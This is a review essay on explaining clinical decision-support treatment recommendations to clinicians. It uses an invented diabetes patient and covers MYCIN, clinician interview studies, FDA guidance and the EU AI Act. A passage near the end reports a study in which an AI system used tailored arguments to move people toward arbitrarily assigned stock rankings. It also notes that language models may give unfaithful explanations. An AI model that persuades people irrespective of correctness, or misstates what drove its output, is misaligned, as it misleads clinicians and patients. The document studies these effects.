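# Explaining Treatment Recommendations from Decision-Support Systems to Clinicians

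## What does a treatment recommendation leave unexplained?

In medicine, a decision-support system is software that takes data about a patient and gives a clinician advice, such as a warning that two drugs interact, a list of likely diagnoses, or a treatment. A treatment recommendation is the treatment, or ranked list of treatments, that the system proposes for a particular patient. An explanation is information that comes with the recommendation to show why the system made it or what supports it.

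The recommendation often matches what the clinician already had in mind, and then the explanation matters little. When the system proposes something else, she has to work out whether it used a fact she overlooked or lacks a fact she knows, which she cannot do from the name of a drug. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, reviewed 217 studies of advice-giving software, from medical expert systems to online shopping, and reported no clear consensus on what makes an explanation good. They also noted the difference between helping people decide better and persuading them towards one particular choice.

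### How systems reach a recommendation

The oldest systems apply rules that people have written. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) describe the design in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. Each rule has an "if" part that identifies a situation and a "then" part that gives a conclusion or an action, and the program chains rules together until it arrives at advice. Today developers often base the rules on clinical guidelines, such as a recommendation that patients with a certain condition get a certain drug.

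Other systems use a model trained on patient records. The developer supplies data on thousands of past patients (ages, laboratory results, drugs, outcomes), and a training procedure fits a mathematical function that turns a new patient's data into a prediction. One model may predict which drug clinicians usually prescribe to such patients, and another may predict which drug will lead to the best outcome. Both can produce the same drug name on the screen, so a clinician can't tell from the name which kind of prediction the model made. No single number in either function corresponds to a medical statement that a clinician could read and dispute.

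Large language models are the newest kind of decision-support system. Developers train them on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, then train them further to follow instructions. They can take a patient's notes in ordinary prose and write a recommendation with reasons for it. Developers also combine approaches, for instance by having a language model search a guideline before it writes.

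### An invented case

An invented patient, a man of 68, has type 2 diabetes and heart failure. He takes metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, at the highest dose he tolerates. His HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past two to three months, is still above his target. He has no symptoms of high glucose, kidney disease, narrowed arteries or frailty. His clinician plans to add gliclazide, which makes the pancreas release more insulin, but the decision-support system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, which makes the kidneys pass glucose into the urine. Below, A is the SGLT2 inhibitor and B is gliclazide.

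Current English guidance favours A. *Type 2 diabetes in adults* (2015), which the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) revised in February 2026, now advises clinicians to offer people with both conditions metformin and an SGLT2 inhibitor, starting the second drug as soon as metformin is at its maximum tolerated dose. If the patient needs further glucose-lowering after these two drugs, the guideline recommends a DPP-4 inhibitor. It recommends insulin or a sulfonylurea, such as gliclazide, only if a DPP-4 inhibitor is unsuitable or does not work.

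NICE's guideline section *Initial medicines* (2026) gives the committee's reasons and some numbers. Over three years, 54 in 1,000 people who did not take an SGLT2 inhibitor went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 26 to 40 in 1,000 who did. Between 10 and 100 in 1,000 people taking one would get a genital infection, and 1 in 1,000 or fewer would have a rare serious event such as diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The committee's strong evidence on hospital admissions came from people at high risk of cardiovascular disease, and it had only limited evidence on people who already have both diabetes and heart failure.

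The clinician's plan could still be reasonable, though. If this man had symptoms of high glucose, NICE would advise considering insulin or a sulfonylurea. It also tells clinicians to check for a previous episode of ketoacidosis before starting an SGLT2 inhibitor. If he had one ten years ago and the only record is a scanned letter that the system does not read, the recommendation follows the guideline but may still be wrong for him.

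### Why treatment is harder to explain than diagnosis

A clinician can often check a diagnosis with a test such as a culture or a biopsy. She can rarely check a treatment choice this way, because whether it was right depends partly on what would have happened under the alternative, which she never observes. Y(A) is what would happen to the invented patient over the next three years on the SGLT2 inhibitor, and Y(B) is what would happen on gliclazide. The benefit of choosing A is the difference between Y(A) and Y(B), but if the clinician prescribes A, she will see only Y(A). The patient may stay out of hospital for three years, but he might have done so on gliclazide too.

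Randomised trials get round this problem for groups. They estimate the average of Y(A) and the average of Y(B) in people assigned to one drug or the other by chance. The NICE figures amount to 14 to 28 fewer people in every 1,000 being admitted to hospital with heart failure over three years. Most of the 1,000 would have avoided admission anyway, and no trial can identify the individuals who benefited. These figures compare people who took an SGLT2 inhibitor with people who did not, rather than A with B. An explanation that put them next to the word "gliclazide" would therefore mislead, even if every number were correct. To compare the drugs, NICE relied largely on network meta-analysis, a method that links trials through the treatments they have in common. In that analysis, metformin with an SGLT2 inhibitor was more effective than metformin with any other single drug at reducing HbA1c, weight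 and cardiovascular events.

Models trained on patient records can also get a drug's effect wrong, because clinicians do not prescribe at random. If they tend to give SGLT2 inhibitors to fitter patients, those patients will do better partly because they were fitter, and the drug will look more effective in the records than it is. Developers can adjust for such differences only if the records contain them.

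Even perfect knowledge of Y(A) and Y(B) would not settle the choice, because the outcomes differ in kind. One patient will accept a fair chance of a genital infection in return for a lower risk of hospital admission, while another who has had such infections repeatedly will not. NICE asks clinicians to take account of personal preferences and to discuss the benefits and risks of each option with the patient. Any ranking of treatments depends on how much weight each outcome is given, and if the explanation leaves out the weights, the clinician cannot tell whether they resemble her patient's priorities.

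Finally, competent clinicians may reasonably disagree about which treatment is best. This situation is called equipoise, a term from the ethics of clinical trials. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Freedman (1987) considered the requirement that an investigator be genuinely uncertain which arm of a trial is better. He argued that if this rules out any preference, trials become almost impossible to start or finish. He proposed judging uncertainty across the profession instead of in each investigator. *Duty and healing*, an account of his life's work, gives the test as "honest disagreement among expert clinicians" about the preferred treatment. On this view, equipoise can exist even when a clinician is quite sure that treatment B is best, if other experts honestly disagree.

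London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, add that expert judgement can be spread in many ways. Experts may be split into two confident camps, for example, or almost all of them may be unsure. A recommendation of a single drug looks the same in both situations, and also when nearly all experts agree. The diabetes case is closer to agreement, at least on the default, because NICE places A well ahead of B, but whether this man is an exception remains open.

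### Kinds of explanation

Designers have several things they can put next to a recommendation. For the invented patient they would look roughly like this:

- A rule trace lists the rules that the system applied and the data that triggered them. The record contains heart failure and a maximum dose of metformin, so the rule for SGLT2 inhibitors applied.
- A feature attribution scores how much each item of patient data contributed to the output. Heart failure might get a large positive score and age a small one. SHAP and LIME are common methods for calculating the scores.
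- Similar cases are past patients whose data resemble this man's, with the treatment each received and how each fared.
- Cited evidence is the guideline passage or the trial that supports the drug.
- A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ about the patient for the system to recommend something else, such as a past episode of ketoacidosis on his record.
- A contrastive explanation states why the system chose A rather than a specified alternative, known as the foil. With gliclazide as the foil, it might point to fewer admissions for heart failure and a lower risk of hypoglycaemia (blood glucose that falls too low).
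- An argumentative explanation sets out reasons for and against each option and how they defeat one another. The risk of ketoacidosis is a reason against A, and a careful check that finds no risk factors weakens it.

Contrastive and argumentative explanations both have exact formal definitions. Even when described informally, the kinds of explanation differ in what they explain. A high score for heart failure in a feature attribution involves no comparison with gliclazide, so the clinician cannot tell from it whether heart failure favours A over B or only favours A over no treatment.

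### Computing an answer and justifying it

An explanation can describe how the software computed its output or justify the treatment medically, and it can easily do one without the other. The clearest example is still MYCIN, a program that a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it found rules that could conclude something about identity, then checked whether the "if" part of each was true, prompting the physician for any facts it needed. Each conclusion carried a certainty factor, a number for the strength of the evidence. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a session in which the program prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, MYCIN displays its current goal,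 which is to determine the category of the organism, and the rule it is trying. Under that rule, if the organism is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen, which MYCIN has already established, and the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY displays the next goal up, identifying the organism.

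When the physician uses the HOW command to ask how MYCIN established the organism's relation to oxygen, the program displays the rule responsible and its certainty factors. When the physician asks the same about the gram stain, MYCIN replies that the physician supplied it at question 11. MYCIN answers HOW by moving down a "history tree" and WHY by moving up it. The tree records every goal in the consultation, the rules MYCIN tried for each goal, and why any rule failed.

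This is hard to fault as an account of the computation. This kind of explanation began as a debugging tool, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own retrospective. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in program code, and the group saw that an English version might also help physicians. In a later survey, physicians ranked good explanations first among their requirements for such a system.

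Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, points out that MYCIN answered WHY only by showing which rule needed a fact and what that rule concluded, which left out the reason for the rule itself. His example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug binds in growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason. MYCIN could give the right advice without it, but a physician who is thinking of overriding the advice needs to know it. If a child has a dangerous infection and the alternatives are poor, discoloured teeth may be an acceptable harm, whereas liver failure would not be, and the rule doesn't show which harm it is meant to prevent. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) give a similar case, a MYCIN rule that pairs the antibiotic carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside but leaves out that the two work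 better together against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic dose. The program could print that it set a reduction factor of 0.75 when blood calcium was high, but not that high calcium makes a dangerous heart rhythm more likely in a patient on digitalis. Swartout compares this to a cook who can follow a recipe successfully without knowing what the baking powder is for. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows use the program and ask questions aloud. When one asked why it proposed a temporary cut in the dose, Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The trials were informal and he did not formally analyze them, so they show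 that clinicians ask such questions but not how often. His remedy was to have a second program write the advice program from a store of medical facts and principles and keep a record of the process, so that the reasons would be available when a user asked.

MYCIN's treatment advice was harder to explain than its diagnoses, and for a time the program could not explain it at all. The difficulty was that choosing the best drug for each suspected organism could mean prescribing four drugs, when a patient should usually get no more than two. *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* (Clancey, 1977) describes a rewritten procedure that ranks the drugs for each organism, proposes small combinations from the top of the rankings, and rejects any that leave a likely organism untreated, duplicate a drug class or are unsafe for the patient. Because the program kept a record of each step, a physician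 could ask why it had not chosen penicillin and learn that the organism was not definitely sensitive to it.

The physician could also enter her own regimen for comparison. In Clancey's example, she prefers ampicillin with gentamicin, while MYCIN has chosen chloramphenicol with gentamicin. The program prints that her regimen combines a first-choice and a third-choice drug, which is not as good as its own combination of a first-choice and a second-choice drug. This is in effect a contrastive explanation, with the physician's plan as the foil, and it accurately reports how the program ranked the two regimens. But it doesn't include how many more patients would recover on one regimen than on the other, or what harm each might do, so she can't tell from it whether the difference is worth changing her plan.

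Language models tend to have the opposite weakness. A current model asked about tetracycline will readily write about growing bone and discoloured teeth, but this may not be a faithful explanation, meaning one that states what actually determined the output. For the invented patient, a language model could write a sound paragraph on heart-failure admissions even if the heart failure in his notes had no effect on its choice. If the paragraph is true, it still gives the clinician a good medical reason to prefer A, and she can check it against the guideline. But she cannot tell from it whether the model used the old letter about ketoacidosis.

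## What do clinicians and regulators ask of an explained recommendation?

In the survey reported in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981), physicians put explanations first among their requirements for a program like MYCIN. Of the 146 physicians who answered, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians. They rated 15 statements about what a program should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

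Physicians gave an average rating of 1.42 to the statement that a program should explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions. The next highest averages were for being portable and available at any time (1.14) and for showing an understanding of its own medical knowledge (0.99). The physicians did not insist on perfection, giving averages of −0.25 to "Should never make an error in treatment planning" and −0.45 to the matching statement about diagnosis. These results are consistent, because physicians who accept that a program will sometimes be wrong need a way to notice its errors.

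More than half of these physicians had chosen to attend a course on the subject, and 46% of the sample had no experience with computers, so many were rating an idea rather than a tool they had used. Still, the demand seems to have been widespread. Academics and private practitioners disagreed about how such programs would affect medicine, but the researchers saw no such split in what the two groups demanded of them. More importantly, the survey did not cover what an explanation should contain.

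### When clinicians want an explanation

*Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (Jacobs, He and colleagues, 2021) examines the content of explained recommendations for one treatment decision, the choice of an antidepressant in primary care. Guidelines give clinicians little help with this choice, so they often use trial and error to find a drug that works. An estimated one-third of patients are still not in remission after trying four drugs.

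The researchers first interviewed ten prescribers at an academic medical centre in half-hour video sessions and showed them mock-ups of a decision-support system. One screen predicted how likely the patient was to drop out of treatment, and a chart showed which entries in the record had contributed to the prediction. Another recommended drugs using rules that two psychopharmacologists had written, such as favouring bupropion for a patient with poor concentration.

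The chart was a feature attribution, and the prescribers found it of little use. One found the features "a little random" and couldn't see how they would change what to do next. The prescribers seldom brought up trust, which surprised the researchers. When asked about it, the prescribers said they had no time during an appointment to work out whether to trust a tool. They would decide that once, and they wanted randomised trials first. It would also help if colleagues used the tool or a major medical society endorsed it.

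For the second round, the researchers replaced the chart with a link to the steps they had taken to validate the model. They also added a table comparing antidepressants, and they let clinicians edit the patient's symptoms to see how the recommendations changed. Eight prescribers tried it, four of them from the first round. They liked the table and the editing, but when the output departed from guidelines or from what they knew, they became confused and often abandoned it. For example, the system predicted a high risk of dropping out for a patient whom one prescriber considered an ordinary, healthy, middle-aged person. That prescriber associated dropping out with substance abuse or bipolar disorder, and wondered who would count as low-risk. Another wanted to know whether the number reflected side effects or a drug that did not work.

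Jacobs and colleagues conclude that designers of systems for short appointments should stop explaining every prediction and instead offer explanations on demand that contrast the advice with the current standard of care. This kind of contrastive explanation, with the standard of care as its foil, suits a system that recommends something unusual. It would not help much in the invented diabetes case, where the system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor in line with NICE guidance and the clinician is the one who departs from it. She needs an explanation with her own plan, gliclazide, as the foil, and the system can provide one only if it has a record of her intended prescription or can predict it.

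### What clinicians would check it against

Yang and colleagues found in *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023) that doctors often settle disagreements with one another by citing studies. Such citations resemble the medical justification that MYCIN's rules left out, and both sides can look up a published trial. A clinician can also check whether the trial excluded patients like hers, which she can't do with a list of feature scores.

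Intensive-care staff in Bristol also wanted evidence, some of them in place of a recommendation. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports two group interviews of about 35 minutes with four nurses and three resident doctors. Consultants, the most senior doctors, could not take part because of staffing problems. Much of the discussion was about whether a patient was ready to leave the unit. One doctor was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action" and preferred to see the data and decide alone. Another would trust a system more if it listed the factors that supported discharge than if it kept declaring patients ready. A nurse thought staff would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this".

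They also described what a computer misses. One doctor insisted on looking at the patient from the end of the bed, because delirium, for instance, can require constant attention that the charts hardly show. A nurse said that a blood pressure that is normal for most people is quite abnormal for certain groups. Another would hesitate to discharge someone who had already been readmitted to intensive care several times, even with good numbers. An explanation that lists the system's inputs helps clinicians who know such things about a patient, because they can see at once whether the system had the same information.

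Clinicians in a more recent study cared less about whether an explanation was right. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Participants saw a system that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate, along with the three main factors behind each warning. The researchers calculated the factors with two methods and showed both sets. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm as the top factor, while the second left it out. This discrepancy did not bother the clinicians much, provided the warning itself was accurate. They valued explanations most for complex or unfamiliar cases and while they were getting to know a tool, and they expected explanations to matter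 less as they gained experience with it.

The researchers chose only cases in which the warning was correct, so we don't know from the interviews whether clinicians would be as relaxed about a misleading explanation for a false alarm. The finding also may not apply to treatment recommendations. A nurse who gets a warning at noon will often know by evening whether the patient deteriorated, and after fifty warnings she has a fair idea of how good the system is. A prescriber would learn much less from fifty treatment recommendations because she never sees how the alternatives would have turned out, so her experience with the system is a poor substitute for an explanation, or at least for evidence from trials.

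### A list of requirements

Together, these studies suggest that an explained recommendation should provide seven things. The middle column of the table applies them to the invented patient.

| Requirement | For the man with diabetes and heart failure | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability to this patient | Which of his conditions count, and does he want to avoid infections more than admissions? | Jacobs and colleagues: prescribers wanted to edit conditions and enter patients' concerns. Clark and colleagues: what is normal varies between patients. |
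| Evidence and its quality | Strong for people at high cardiovascular risk, limited for people who already have both conditions | Yang and colleagues: doctors cite studies to one another. Clark and colleagues: staff wanted evidence with any suggestion. |
| Uncertainty | The estimate runs from 14 to 28 fewer admissions per 1,000 | Weak support. Jacobs and colleagues: a risk score was hard to interpret without the spread across all patients. |
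| Reliability of the system | How its recommendations performed in a trial with similar patients | Jacobs and colleagues: prescribers wanted validation studies. Rahman and colleagues: accuracy mattered more than consistent explanations. |
| What data it lacked | It did not read scanned letters | Jacobs and colleagues: prescribers noticed that pregnancy and suicidality were missing. Clark and colleagues: charts omit what staff see at the bedside. |
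| Alternatives | Gliclazide and a DPP-4 inhibitor next to the SGLT2 inhibitor | Jacobs and colleagues: prescribers wanted all appropriate drugs side by side. Clark and colleagues: staff preferred options to orders. |
| Brevity | A line or two, with the rest a click away | Jacobs and colleagues and Clark and colleagues: clinicians had little time and too many screens. |

There is surprisingly little support for the requirement to show uncertainty, given how much uncertainty treatment decisions involve. Jacobs's clinical collaborators lacked a sense of whether a score was high or low compared with other patients, which is different from a margin of error. The better argument for the requirement is that uncertainty can affect the decision. A clinician may change her plan if she thinks the benefit of the SGLT2 inhibitor is certain, but not if she knows it might be half as large.

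The evidence for the whole list is modest. Outside Yang's study, it comes from interviews with 35 people at hospitals in three countries, and only the antidepressant interviews were mainly about choosing a drug. Interviews like these are good at revealing needs that designers had not thought of, such as the wish to edit a patient's symptoms, but poor at showing how common a need is or whether meeting it improves decisions. In one experiment, clinicians' reports of how useful an explanation was did not predict how much it influenced them.

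### Where the requirements conflict

An explanation that fully met the first six requirements would take several minutes to read. Clark and colleagues recommend layers, with a short summary on top and more detail for anyone who clicks, and Jacobs's explanations on demand work similarly. Both designs rely on the clinician to notice that she needs more detail. That is reasonable when the recommendation surprises her, but a gap in the data is easiest to miss when the system agrees with her. If she had already planned to prescribe the SGLT2 inhibitor, for example, she would have no reason to open the second layer, so she would not learn of the letter about ketoacidosis, and it would remain missing from the system's data.

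Listing missing data in the top layer works if the gap is specific, for example "one scanned letter from the diabetes clinic, not read". It works less well if every patient's screen carries the same line about scanned documents. Clinicians are known to ignore or override alerts that come at the wrong moment, and they would probably soon stop reading this line too. The designer therefore has to decide which gaps could change the recommendation. An unread letter from a diabetes clinic could change a recommendation for an SGLT2 inhibitor, but one from a dentist probably couldn't.

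Junior and senior clinicians may also need different amounts of explanation. Two participants in the study by Rahman and colleagues raised experience, and one of them, a senior nurse, thought that explanations were mainly for junior staff who were still learning. But seniority is a crude guide. The prescribers whom Jacobs and colleagues interviewed had been prescribing antidepressants for over twelve years on average, yet many were comfortable with SSRIs, the most common type, and unsure about everything else. It would make more sense to vary the explanation with the clinician's familiarity with the particular decision, although familiarity is harder for a system to determine than job title. Juniors are also less likely to notice when a plausible explanation is wrong, so giving them more explanation is only safe if it includes something they can check, like the guideline passage.

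Clinicians in both the antidepressant and the Bristol interviews wanted to see several options, partly because a list leaves the decision to them. But one Bristol doctor worried that a list of three options might lead a clinician to consider only those three and miss a fourth. A longer list would reduce this risk, but it takes more time to read and gives weak options the same space as strong ones. Letting clinicians add their own plan to the comparison, as MYCIN did, avoids some of this problem because the list then includes at least one treatment that the system did not choose.

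### The American test: can the clinician review the basis?

US law calls for explanations indirectly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software that supports diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current guidance on which software qualifies for the exclusion. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the version of 29 January 2026, which replaced one issued three weeks earlier. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets four conditions that are law.

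The first condition excludes software that analyses medical images or signals. The second is that the software works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline. The third is that it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. Under the fourth, which concerns explanation, the developer must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about an individual patient.

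A system that used the invented patient's diagnoses, his drugs and a single HbA1c result could meet all four conditions. If the developer added readings from a continuous glucose monitor, the system would become a device however well it explained its recommendations, because the FDA treats a stream of readings as a signal.

An opaque system that fails the fourth condition could still reach hospitals legally, but it would count as a device, and its developer would have to meet the FDA's ordinary requirements. So American law does not give clinicians a right to an explanation, but it regulates developers more lightly if they provide one.

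The FDA's recommendations for meeting the fourth condition overlap a good deal with what clinicians asked for. According to the text that Innolitics transcribes, the software or its labelling should give:

- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they have to be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated it, with enough about the data and clinical studies for a clinician to judge whether they represent her patients
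- information about the individual patient, including what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted data.

The FDA expects this whether or not the software is complex or proprietary. It also warns against information overload and suggests putting the most decision-relevant information first and making more detail available, much like the layers the Bristol staff wanted. It asks that recommendations rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". The letter about ketoacidosis is clearly material. A system that detects that it skipped a document can at least report the omission, but it cannot do so for a letter that never reached the electronic record.

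The January revision also changed how the FDA treats software that recommends a single treatment. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, software previously had to provide a list of options to stay outside device regulation. Now the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example in the guidance is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

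This leniency depends on a medical judgement, and the clinician may disagree with the one built into the system. A developer could argue from NICE-style guidance that only the SGLT2 inhibitor is appropriate for the invented patient. His clinician would disagree if she knew about the ketoacidosis. Equipoise means that more than one treatment is appropriate, so a system that shows only one would fall outside the exception. A ranked list is safer for the developer because the FDA accepts it as a recommendation without the exception.

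The FDA reasons that a professional with no time to review the basis of a recommendation will tend to rely on it, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth condition however well it explains its recommendations. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that earlier guidance placed this limit under the third condition, and that the agency still has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical. In the FDA's examples, a program that predicts cardiovascular events can qualify for leniency, but not if it predicts them for the next 24 hours. The Australian deterioration-warning software, with its eight-hour horizon, would therefore almost certainly count as a device.

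### The European rules: interpretation, oversight and a right for patients

The European Union's AI Act is more direct and imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, or because it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by the existing safety laws listed in Annex I. Those laws include the medical device regulations, and most high-risk treatment recommenders will qualify by the second route. An earlier proposal would have moved medical devices to a part of Annex I where very little of the Act applies directly, but Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the final compromise left them where they were.

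Article 13, on transparency, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately (official text as amended to July 2026, from the European Commission's *Article 13* page). The provider is the company that develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital. The instructions for use must include the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce that accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance on particular groups of people. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

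The European Commission's *Article 14* page, on human oversight, lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do: understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly with the tools available, and disregard or override that output when they see fit. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. A provider can satisfy the wording on automation bias by making clinicians aware of it. The article sets no standard for whether that awareness makes them better at rejecting bad recommendations.

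The third provision gives patients, but not their clinicians, a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems on the Annex III list, so if the diabetes system is high-risk only because it is a medical device, the patient can't use Article 86 to ask the hospital why he got an SGLT2 inhibitor.

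Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national bodies. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for those in products under Annex I, including medical devices. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

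The Commission may also narrow the duties for medical devices before they take effect. The same law requires it to specify by August 2027 which requirements it will limit for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well, and these can include Articles 13 and 14.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a data protection think tank, notes that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, except for provisions with their own dates. Article 86 has no date of its own, so it seems to be in force. But it covers only systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and the rules for classifying them do not apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether a patient could rely on Article 86 before then.

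### What the rules leave undefined

The American and European rules both concern whether a professional can understand a recommendation, but neither specifies what she should compare it with. A screen could cite the guideline passage on SGLT2 inhibitors, summarise the trials, list the patient's data and report how the developer validated the software. That would cover nearly everything the FDA recommends under the fourth condition without mentioning gliclazide. The clinician would know why the SGLT2 inhibitor is a good drug for such patients, but not how much worse her own plan is.

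The rules are also vague about whether an explanation has to be faithful. "The basis" of a recommendation could be the medical evidence that supports it or the computation that produced it. These are nearly the same for a program that applies guideline rules, but they can differ completely for a language model. The FDA comes closer to requiring faithfulness because it wants the clinician to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. But its recommendations on this condition include no way to test whether the software used the reasons it displays. Article 13's "interpret" is even less specific, and because of the words "where applicable", a provider whose system can't explain its output may have nothing to declare about explanation.

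The rules also do not set a level of understanding that clinicians must reach. The American condition concerns what the developer intends, and the FDA suggests usability testing only "in some cases". The European articles require that people be "enabled" to interpret and override the system's output. Neither jurisdiction goes further and requires developers to show that clinicians reject the system's wrong recommendations more often when they see the explanation, which would be a test of appropriate reliance.

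Time may be the hardest of these problems. The FDA assumes that, outside emergencies, a professional can review the basis of each recommendation and decide independently. Choosing an antidepressant is not an emergency, yet the prescribers Jacobs and colleagues interviewed said they could not do this in an ordinary appointment, which lasts about 20 minutes in American primary care. They planned to decide once whether the tool was good and then use it. Even if a system gave them everything the guidance recommends, they would still rely on it in roughly the way the fourth condition is meant to prevent.

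## When should a recommendation change a clinician's decision?

In the invented case, the clinician has planned gliclazide and the system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor. One good ground for switching would be a reason she has not considered. If she did not know that NICE now advises an SGLT2 inhibitor for people with both diabetes and heart failure, the guideline passage gives her such a reason, and she can act on it whatever she thinks of the software. But if she knows the guideline and chose gliclazide because of the old episode of ketoacidosis, citing the guideline again adds nothing, because she has already weighed it and would be counting it twice if she switched because of it now.

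A clinician could also change her decision because she has evidence that the system is more reliable than she is on this case. She can then sensibly follow the recommendation without knowing the reason for it, as a GP may follow a specialist's advice. But the evidence has to apply to the case. A trial in which the system outperformed clinicians is good evidence about patients whose records the system can read, and much weaker evidence about a patient whose most important document is a scanned letter it cannot read.

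Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain when it is worth judging advice case by case. If a system's errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is to always follow it if it is better on average than the user, and never follow it if it is worse. If the errors have a pattern, a user who recognises it can do better than either policy. Letters the system has not read would produce such a pattern, because they would mostly affect patients with a long history on paper.

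Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and rejecting it when it is worse. "Better" can refer to how the decision turned out or to what the clinician could have expected beforehand. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues for the second reading, using the example of two identical loan applications that get identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so judged by outcomes, following the advice was right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart. Likewise, two patients with the same data can fare differently on the same drug. The clinician can only aim to follow the system when she has grounds to expect it to do better than she would.

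### Persuading, discriminating and teaching

An explanation persuades a clinician if it makes her more likely to follow a recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is correct. It helps her discriminate if it makes her more likely to follow correct recommendations and less likely to follow wrong ones. It teaches her if it improves her own judgement, so that she makes a better plan for the next similar patient even without the system. One guideline passage could do all three. To separate these effects, a researcher has to include some wrong recommendations and later test clinicians without the system.

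*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) comes close to measuring the effect of persuasion alone. In the study, 240 people ranked three stocks that were about equally good investments, discussed them with an AI system, and ranked them again. The researchers assigned the system one of the six possible rankings to argue for, so moving towards it had no particular merit. When the system tailored its arguments to a participant's values and circumstances, the share of people who reconsidered rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Participants who received tailored arguments felt more influenced but did not rate the system as more correct or more trustworthy. Prescribing differs from choosing stocks, but when treatments are in equipoise, experts can likewise defend more than one answer. In such cases, a tailored explanation could change what clinicians prescribe without benefiting any patient.

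Persuading clinicians to follow advice does harm when the advice is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and researchers often attribute it to automation bias, a tendency that clinicians should stay aware of under the EU's AI Act. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) links it to algorithm aversion, in which people reject output from a machine that they would have accepted from a human.

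*The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015) studied eight primary care clinicians who used a prototype to diagnose balance disorders. Fuller explanations increased their trust but led them to over-rely on the system. When the explanations were less detailed, they questioned the system and relied too much on themselves. Eight clinicians are too few to measure the size of either effect, but a later review of 45 studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), also concluded that explanations can increase clinicians' trust and may lead them to trust incorrect recommendations too much.

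### Weight of advice

When the recommendation is a number, such as a dose, researchers can measure how far it moved the clinician. The usual measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

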